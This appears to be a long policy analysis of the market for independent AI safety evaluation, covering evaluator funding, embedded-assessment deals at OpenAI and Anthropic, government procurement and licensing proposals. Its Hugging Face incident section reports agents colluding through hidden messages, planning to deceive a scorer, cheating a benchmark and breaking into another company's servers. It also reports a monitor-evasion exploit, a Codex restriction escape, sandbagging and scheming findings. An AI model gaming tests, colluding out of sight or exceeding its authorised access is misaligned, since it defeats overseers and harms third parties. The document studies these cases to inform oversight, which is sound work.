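Security testing has better commercial prospects than most evaluation, for the same reasons that guardrails sell. If a tester hands over a working attack, the developer's engineers can quickly reproduce it and check what they paid for. The developer may also lose customers if attackers find the same hole first. Even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would have reason to buy some of this work. Security testing is therefore a better candidate for the market test than tests for scheming, but the same incentives suggest that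 developers would do much of it themselves if the suppliers disappeared.

Apollo sells tests for deception, sabotage and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that suspects it is being tested. Ordinary demand for these tests should be much weaker. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's contributions to 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which twelve were OpenAI's, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. OpenAI therefore looks like a repeat buyer, and its use of Apollo's work began long before the public pledges of autumn 2026. But the list gives no fees, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI paid enough to cover Apollo's costs, or paid at all.

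The list also shows how much Apollo's access depends on a single developer. When one client accounts for three-quarters of the work, the future fees at stake (F in the economic theory's leniency condition) are large. Apollo has nonetheless reported unwelcome results. It found that an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) it had observed. Most of its recent findings on OpenAI's models are milder, typically that a new model is no riskier than its predecessors. This is not evidence of favouritism, because the models themselves may have differed.

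METR takes no money from AI developers. It is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in commitments made over six months. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

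These donations let METR do work that a developer might not buy. Projects in METR's *Updates* include investigations of AI incidents and repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The donations also make METR the kind of free competitor that Eric, the RippleMatch co-founder, warned evaluation businesses about, and a developer that uses METR can advertise that its reviewer was unpaid. METR's success is therefore little evidence of how much commercial demand exists, and may hide some of it.

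### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, outsiders mostly tested models that were about to go on sale. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered that model.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened between 7 and 13 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a "flag" as proof. This can't be done for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software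 from the same repository, and some noticed traces of other agents' activity there. One of them started leaving messages in directory names.

About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating, so they then studied how to deceive it. Some hoped that records of other runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the group was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

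Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises. They first visited for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Each return visit improved their evidence, which grew from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion to about 1,300, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main board. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents.

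Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by their own assistants, and they caught some of the assistants' mistakes only after a long time.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and agreed seven questions with the investigators, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions concerned which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The investigators had no mandate to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the damage to its own systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. Their findings therefore include a great deal about the agents but much less about whether OpenAI has made a recurrence less likely.

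OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrased others. The public version stated that, apart from marked redactions, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR was not paid for the work, so the pressure came entirely from the value of being invited again.

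### From embarrassment to pledges

The attack hit another company, so most of the harm was external in Shavell's terms, though OpenAI bore some of it through publicity. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" the same day. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published.

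Accounts differ on whether anyone compelled OpenAI to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, credits the company with acting voluntarily. ITPro emphasises political pressure, and OpenAI itself links the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Either way, a purchase that fulfils a public promise counts as mandated demand, so the agreements that followed can't pass the market test until developers renew them for other reasons. The pledges did shift demand from checking finished products towards monitoring models in training and internal use, where the July attack had begun.

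### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic moved first and chose a commercial supplier. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the lead. Faculty's staff are to evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and test safeguards. Anthropic describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let embedded evaluators follow training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

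Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For Anthropic, $1 billion spread evenly would be $200 million a year, nearly three times the total METR raised in its six-month drive. The $1 billion is not a price for evaluations, because it is an expected investment rather than an order, and the companies describe it as going toward building capacity, which could include training, software or computing.

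The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the matter is urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In effect, Anthropic accepts that a developer shouldn't pay its own examiner for long.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter the same day on what independence requires. Under its terms, evaluators shouldn't belong to a frontier developer, take payment that depends on their findings, or have other significant commercial business with the company. These conditions allow direct funding. The last condition is more awkward for a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, since its other work may grow when clients trust the models it examines. A specialist evaluator has less to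 gain from that trust but is less able to survive losing a client.

METR was negotiating with Anthropic to do some of the embedded work with its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture may do similar work for other developers. If several developers hired Accenture, it would depend less on each of them for income.

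### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI made agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research group Transluce, on terms that vary a good deal. Goodfire's work is closer to engineering help for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
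|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Five-year investment plans | Four months, team of six | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December |
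| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | No settled rules | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
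| Pay | Anthropic pays | OpenAI's general policy is to offer pay | None, under METR's policy | None; OpenAI covers computing |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to establish whether training rewards subversion by the models, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. This work addresses catastrophic risk as directly as anything else sold in this market. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

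The rule on conversations is tighter. thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team routinely ignores a certain alarm, and there were logs, Apollo could check them and publish. If there were no records and OpenAI declined to confirm the practice, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

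METR's assignment concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. METR may set its own priorities within one large training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assignment is narrower than METR proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the plainest account of the restrictions. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will study at least one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints. A damaging result would therefore reach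 people senior enough to act on it, even if it is never made public. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. The pilot doesn't include this information, which would help to answer the last question of the risk test.

### Access that falls short of the pledge

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the assessors may talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Casual remarks can point investigators to problems they wouldn't have known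 to ask about.

Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A company has secrets to protect, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry them to a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

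Mowshowitz sees a more serious gap in the fact that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor can find every flaw in a training run without noticing that managers ignored the company's release policy. Anthropic has said it intends to include this kind of verification, but its detailed terms are not yet public, as those of OpenAI's assessors are, and they may also turn out to be less generous than the announcement suggests.

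OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly abandoning it. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access.

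The dismissed employees aren't neutral witnesses, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them. But they agree on the central fact with Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Even if each dismissal was justified, the dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn, because employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to share will say less to outsiders, including in meetings that OpenAI has approved.

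### Measured against the AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework from January 2026, offers a scale for comparing such arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published the framework, whose 47 co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce. The framework's main argument, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), is that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

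OpenAI's November agreements belong near the bottom of that scale. Each covers a chosen part of the company's work, and those with Apollo and Transluce end after a few months or weeks. They give more access than testing through the interface customers use, but OpenAI still selects much of the material. Accenture's staff could reach a higher level if they stay for years with the access Anthropic has described. A long stay wouldn't be enough on its own, because a company can still limit what auditors see.

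The Hugging Face investigation shows how an investigation could resist deception by the company supplying its data. Most of the transcripts OpenAI supplied were missing a small amount of activity, apparently in part because of technical resets. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence of redaction. They also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back a large group of transcripts, the investigators would have been unable to trace many of the messages. The check worked because they could compare the transcripts with the messages, but both came from OpenAI, and a determined company could have altered them together.

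The evaluator's questions may also need protection, since a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. Google DeepMind staff describe a pilot in which the company can't see the evaluator's test prompts. They consider this most useful for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments.

### Findings that changed something

The best evidence for the last question of the risk test is a decision that changed after an outsider's report. The review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download, is among the better documented cases. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what criminals might achieve after release. It asked outsiders to criticise this experiment because few of them could have afforded to repeat it. OpenAI says their recommendations changed the final training process, and it published its reasons for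 rejecting others. METR published its own summary, so outsiders can compare the two accounts. The reviewers improved the measurement of a risk, which is valuable, but even without them OpenAI might have decided to release the model.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood red-teamed the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the patches.

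This is probably the strongest case that outside testing reduced catastrophic risk. A blind spot in the monitoring of internal agents is a plausible step towards losing control of them, and OpenAI hadn't closed this one but reports that it now has. The case is weak evidence about the market, since METR's work for developers is unpaid and the exercise began about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended.

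Government testers have had similar effects. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British testing institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate users or reach system resources. OpenAI patched them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and more than a dozen British reports on biological misuse led to fixes that included retraining. The institutes don't sell these tests to OpenAI, so a commercial supplier of the same tests would contribute only if it found problems the institutes miss.

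Releases that an outsider stopped are harder to find. The nearest case is the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Apollo recommended against releasing that version and that Anthropic's later changes halved the rate of scheming. Apollo's own list confirms the finding about deception. Neither source shows how much Anthropic had already discovered for itself, and developers revise early snapshots anyway. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic released the model without one, so Apollo's assessment was not a condition of that release.

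These cases fit the prediction that developers will pay for tests more readily than they will delay a release. Patching a monitor or adjusting an experiment takes some engineers' time, and none of these cases shows a developer holding back a finished model because an outsider told it to.

### What selective disclosure hides

Outsiders often can't see who did the testing. One company in the Future of Life Institute's survey said it used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred not to name them. Without names, outsiders can't check whether the testers were competent or had other business with the company.

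Unfavourable findings may also be missing, and omitting even a few could mislead readers. Suppose a developer commissions 20 assessments, of which five are seriously critical. If it approves all the favourable ones and only two of the critical ones for publication, readers see two critical reports out of 17, or about 12 per cent, when the true share is 25 per cent. There is no evidence that OpenAI suppresses reports in this way, but the approval clause means outsiders cannot rule it out unless the developer also publishes a list of every assessment it commissions.

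Even a published report can contain only a small part of what the customer received. OpenAI received 61 pages on the test of its monitoring system, but the public version was a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, which gave them weaker disclosure rights than METR had in the Hugging Face investigation. Both expect more openness next time.

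Prices are the most serious omission for applying the market test. Repeat engagements, such as Apollo's twelve for OpenAI, show that a customer came back, but not whether the fees covered the supplier's costs. If fees were published, readers could compare them with spending on staff and computing. They could also see whether developers pay more for thorough work than for quick work, and so whether Akerlof's problem of good suppliers leaving the market has begun.

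METR estimates that six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free credits. At that rate, a four-month engagement would cost millions of dollars in computing alone. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, an increase they might not have been able to buy. Without it, they couldn't have got through the transcripts in the time they had.

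## What governments buy and require

Governments publish many of the prices that developers keep confidential. Procurement notices usually list the supplier, the subject and the price, so they are a good public record of what evaluations cost. Governments also create demand when they require developers to hire assessors or persuade them to promise to do so.

### The European AI Office's technical help

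The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help in six lots, worth €9.08 million in total according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser on EU procurement, lists the budget of each lot.

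| Lot | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The first three lots make up €5.6 million, or 62 per cent of the money. The Commission set these budgets before it saw any bids, so the contracts may be worth less.

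The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets similar tasks for the five lots on particular risks. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause the harm and what test result should count as alarming. It then builds new evaluations that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public ones into the same scheme, and writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk. The AI Office can also order red-teaming or experiments with human participants, and receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

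FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches and red-teams AI systems, leads the group that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and the risk-modelling group SaferAI as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors. If the contract is worth the full budget, the six organisations will share €1.8 million over three years. That averages €100,000 a year each, which might pay for one experienced engineer. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of free credits.

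METR has a contract to support the AI Office's methods for assessing loss of control, the subject of the third lot, though METR names neither the lot nor the sum. The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy, and its partners. According to the firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), they will work until the end of 2028, and Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for model makers. The procurement adviser had complained that AI tenders go to the same consultants because they know the paperwork, but specialists in AI safety won the weapons lot.

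These contracts do well on the risk test. Most of the money goes to work on possible catastrophes, and a developer has little reason to pay for secret tests that a regulator may use against it. The results can also change a decision. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and under Article 93 the Commission can ask the company to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. Whether the Commission would do that to a large American developer depends partly on political will and partly on staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 40 people in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

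### British contracts

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and buys part of the work from outside. In July 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on hacking and on what models can do autonomously. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice on the official procurement site Find Tender, records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. The institute gave quality 70 per cent of the marks and price 20 per cent. To weight quality so heavily, it must think it can recognise good work, which buyers in Akerlof's market for used cars cannot do.

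Several other contracts pay for human uplift studies, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. *Human Uplift Studies*, from Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, describes a randomised trial by Imperial College Projects in which people with varying expertise carry out a biology task.

The table lists twelve of the institute's contracts. The third column shows whether each one concerns biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk. The sources also include Contracts Finder (2024), which is a second official site, and PublicTechnology, which reports on government technology.

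| Supplier | Work | Those three risks? | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomous capabilities | Yes | £5,000,000 | Find a Tender |
| Prolific | Participants for studies of uplift and other effects on people | Unclear | £5,000,000 | Stotles |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund that buys evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Partly | £2,300,000 | Contracts Finder |
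| Faculty | Getting past models' safeguards, biological data, targeted scam messages | Partly | £1,054,475 | Contracts Finder |
| RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | Yes | £692,955 | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | New attacks on frontier models, and defences | Partly | about £460,000 | PublicTechnology |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | No | £348,959 | Stotles |
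| Faculty | Mapping attacks on closed models and their safeguards | Partly | £298,630 | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards | Yes | £293,151 | Contracts Finder |
| FutureHouse | Biological evaluations of models that can use tools | Yes | £235,084 | Find a Tender |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory trial of biological uplift | Yes | £210,281 | Stotles |
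| SaferAI | Review of the institute's own risk-assessment methods | No | £63,543 | Find a Tender |

Two more notices on Find a Tender cover chemistry and biology, one for £400,000 of automated benchmarks and another for £950,000 of further evaluations and expert grading. The fourteen contracts total about £17.3 million, though they aren't the institute's whole outside spending. At least 45 per cent of that total is for work on biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk. The share rises to 69 per cent if the four contracts marked "partly" are included.

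Most of the remaining money goes to Prolific. According to Find a Tender, its contract covers about 20 uplift studies with an average of 200 people for four hours each, or 16,000 hours in total. It also covers 20 to 40 studies of AI's wider effects on people, mostly with about 1,000 participants for between 10 and 90 minutes, which could take from 3,300 to 60,000 hours. Uplift studies could therefore account for anywhere from about a fifth to about four-fifths of the participant hours.

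The institute has bought from several suppliers more than once. Faculty had also received £487,325 for AI safety research in September 2023, according to Contracts Finder, which brings its total to £1.84 million over three contracts. Pattern Labs and RAND Europe each won two. The institute could have hired someone else, so these are real repeat sales of work on dangerous capabilities, and neither Faculty nor Pattern Labs is a charity that depends on donors. They are among the better candidates for the market test, but the institute awarded several of the early contracts without competition. No other supplier could bid for Faculty's £1.05 million contract, for example. The notice for FutureHouse's contract gives technical reasons why no one else could do the work.

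Government work can also build a supplier that developers later hire, as it did with Faculty. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that Faculty was working for OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the institute by January 2026, when Accenture announced it would buy the firm. Anthropic chose Faculty as an embedded evaluator eight months later.

The British government also pays to develop the wider market. In January 2026 it awarded £10.5 million, more than any contract in the table, for a Centre for AI Measurement run by the company that manages the National Physical Laboratory. According to Find a Tender, the centre's tasks include helping industry develop and check new products for AI assurance (services that test or certify AI systems). The centre's methods could help private buyers tell thorough suppliers from shallow ones. The subsidy doesn't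 show whether those buyers want assurance for catastrophic risks.

### The same supplier, different threats

Pattern Labs sells similar skills to OpenAI and to the British government. The government's six-month contract from September 2024 paid for new attacks that make a model help with seriously harmful tasks, such as developing chemical or biological weapons, fraud or election interference. PublicTechnology reports that the contract left out more common attacks, such as those that steal user data or interrupt a service. Most businesses wouldn't ask for this kind of work. A bank that buys a filter against prompt injection, for example, cares mainly about the common attacks.

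The contract also required Pattern Labs' researchers to meet weekly with one of the institute's researchers. These meetings give the buyer the verifiability required in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, but only because the institute employs people who understand the attacks.

A government still needs to act on what it buys. The British institute can't order a company to withdraw a model, and it influences developers by cooperating with them. For example, OpenAI retrained its safeguards after British reports on biological misuse.

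American agencies have bought both kinds of work. Before its European contract, SecureBio received an award from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for biological evaluations, which address one of the three risks, but it doesn't disclose the sum (SecureBio 2026). The Department of Defense's one-year contract with Scale AI served the department's own needs as a user of language models. Testing whether a model gives officers reliable answers has much less to do with mass casualties.

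### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act obliges companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they do. Its chapter on safety and security brings in outside evaluators by the following steps:

1. The developer looks for an evaluator with expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The evaluator has to agree to protect commercial secrets.
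2. The developer provides enough access, information and time. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.
3. The evaluator tests the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and the model's answers without permission.
4. The developer takes the findings into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and includes available reports from outside evaluators in the report it sends to the AI Office.

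The developer chooses the evaluator and normally pays them. It may go without an evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed for the same risk. It may also do so if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

Both exceptions are reasonable, but they depend on the developer's judgement. A company that wants to avoid an awkward report could argue that its new model resembles the last one. The AI Office is the main check on this, because it can run its own evaluation under Article 92, using the private tests its contractors are now building. An unfavourable report doesn't automatically block a release, but it gives the AI Office grounds to ask questions.

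### Licensed assessors in California and Congress

Under the EU code, no government approves evaluators in advance. In June 2025 Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed a framework in which, as CNBC describes it, a government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. An assessor would need a licence before its tests of a developer could count as verification.

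In September 2026 California became the first state to adopt a framework of this kind, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law establishing it and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. A licence lets the state exclude incompetent assessors and punish dishonest ones. A registry helps buyers find auditors, but it screens out bad ones only if the state sets conditions for entry and removes auditors who break them.

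The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act would bring IVOs into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, and Fathom helped draft it. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs.

Fathom calls its framework a marketplace, which implies that developers would choose among the licensed organisations and pay the one they chose. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, also worries that evaluators will become beholden to large developers for revenue, which makes sense only if developers are paying. A developer that fails isn't verified, and how much this hurts depends on what verification is worth. If a developer needs it to release a model, failure could cost billions. If a court accepts it as evidence of due care, a failed developer faces higher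 expected damages, up to the limit of what it can pay. If customers ignore the label, losing it would cost very little.

Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company supports the IVO provision. This support could mean that the companies expect gentle assessors, or that they expect regulation anyway and prefer one national rule to a different one in each state. Lehane has written that OpenAI would rather see technical assessments required at the federal level, which is consistent with the second explanation.

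### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took effect sooner than any of this legislation could because it isn't law. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, under the Accord a company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models breaking into systems by themselves. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator then each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

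National Law Review compares this structure to the one banks and public companies use for other risks. It also lists what the Accord leaves open, including the auditor's qualifications, the meaning of independence, the testing method, and whether anyone publishes the results. No agency supervises the promises, and breaking them carries no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

An auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what is intended. If a developer monitors only a tenth of its internal agents' actions and the monitor works as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. A good auditor would point out the gap, but the developer could write the contract so that the auditor isn't asked to, and even a careful audit could then make the controls look more adequate than they are.

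The timetable makes the problem worse. CNA reported that the White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the board committees are also to aim to meet by then. A company therefore has to settle what its auditor will check before it knows the minimum standards, unless the contract allows the scope to change later.

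The White House statement names no auditors. Anthropic already has Faculty, whose promised role is close to what the Accord describes. OpenAI's November agreements fit less well because they don't cover the company's compliance with its own safety practices. Of these, Apollo's work on detecting subversion comes closest. OpenAI may need another auditor, or it may treat the existing agreements as sufficient, and the Accord gives nobody the authority to overrule that decision.

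| | EU code of practice | IVO framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer, within the code's conditions | Government licenses; the developer probably picks from those licensed | The developer |
| Who pays | Normally the developer | Probably the developer | The developer, unless the assessor declines payment |
| Standard | The code's rules on testing, with the developer's own limits on acceptable risk | Safety criteria that go with the licence | The developer's own controls, with minimum standards due in January 2027 |
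| After a bad report | The developer must weigh it; the Commission can seek changes or restrict the model | The developer isn't verified, and the law decides what that costs | The board committee should see that problems are fixed; no penalty |

### Would licensing prevent rubber-stamping?

Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence gives the evaluator more to lose. In the earlier example of the leniency condition, leniency paid because honesty cost the evaluator $3 million and the expected penalty was $2 million. If exposure also cost it a licence worth $100 million, its total loss would rise from $40 million to $140 million and the expected penalty to $7 million, so honesty would pay. Freedman is therefore right about faults that are fairly likely to come to light.

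His argument is weaker for rare catastrophes. If only one lenient report in 200 came to light, the same evaluator would expect to lose $700,000, far less than the $3 million it gained by being lenient. The licensing authority would have to look for leniency itself. If it repeated a random tenth of all evaluations and caught half of the lenient reports among them, the chance of exposure would rise to about 5.5 per cent and the expected penalty to $7.7 million. On these numbers, the inspections do more to keep evaluators honest than the licence does, although neither would be enough alone.

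Inspection doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient assessor. Two IVOs might both meet the licensing criteria, though one wants 20 days with a model and reports every doubt, while the other finishes in five days and runs only the required tests. A developer in a hurry will hire the second, and the authority has no reason to punish that IVO, because it has done everything the licence requires. Its competitor then has to work faster and investigate less, or lose clients. Licensing in this case prevents fraud and sets a minimum standard, and the market settles near that minimum. The problem is worst for new dangers, since an authority can't require a test for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

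The obvious remedy is for the authority, rather than the developer, to choose the IVO for each model and pay it from a levy on all developers, a form of the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants in the long run. A smaller step would be to let developers choose but make them publish every assessment they commission, so that a company that changed assessors after a bad report would have to explain itself. Both would reduce competition among assessors to find better methods, which is the intended advantage of Fathom's marketplace. That loss seems acceptable as long as the companies under examination would otherwise choose their own assessors. New York City has already tried leaving the choice to the company, in its rule on audits of hiring algorithms.

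Any strict scheme also needs enough assessors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation ecosystem is "not robust enough right now". If an authority licensed only three or four organisations, developers would have fewer to choose from, but the authority would hesitate to revoke a licence because the remaining assessors couldn't take on the extra work. Large consulting firms can hire faster than specialist nonprofits, so a sudden deadline such as 31 December favours them.

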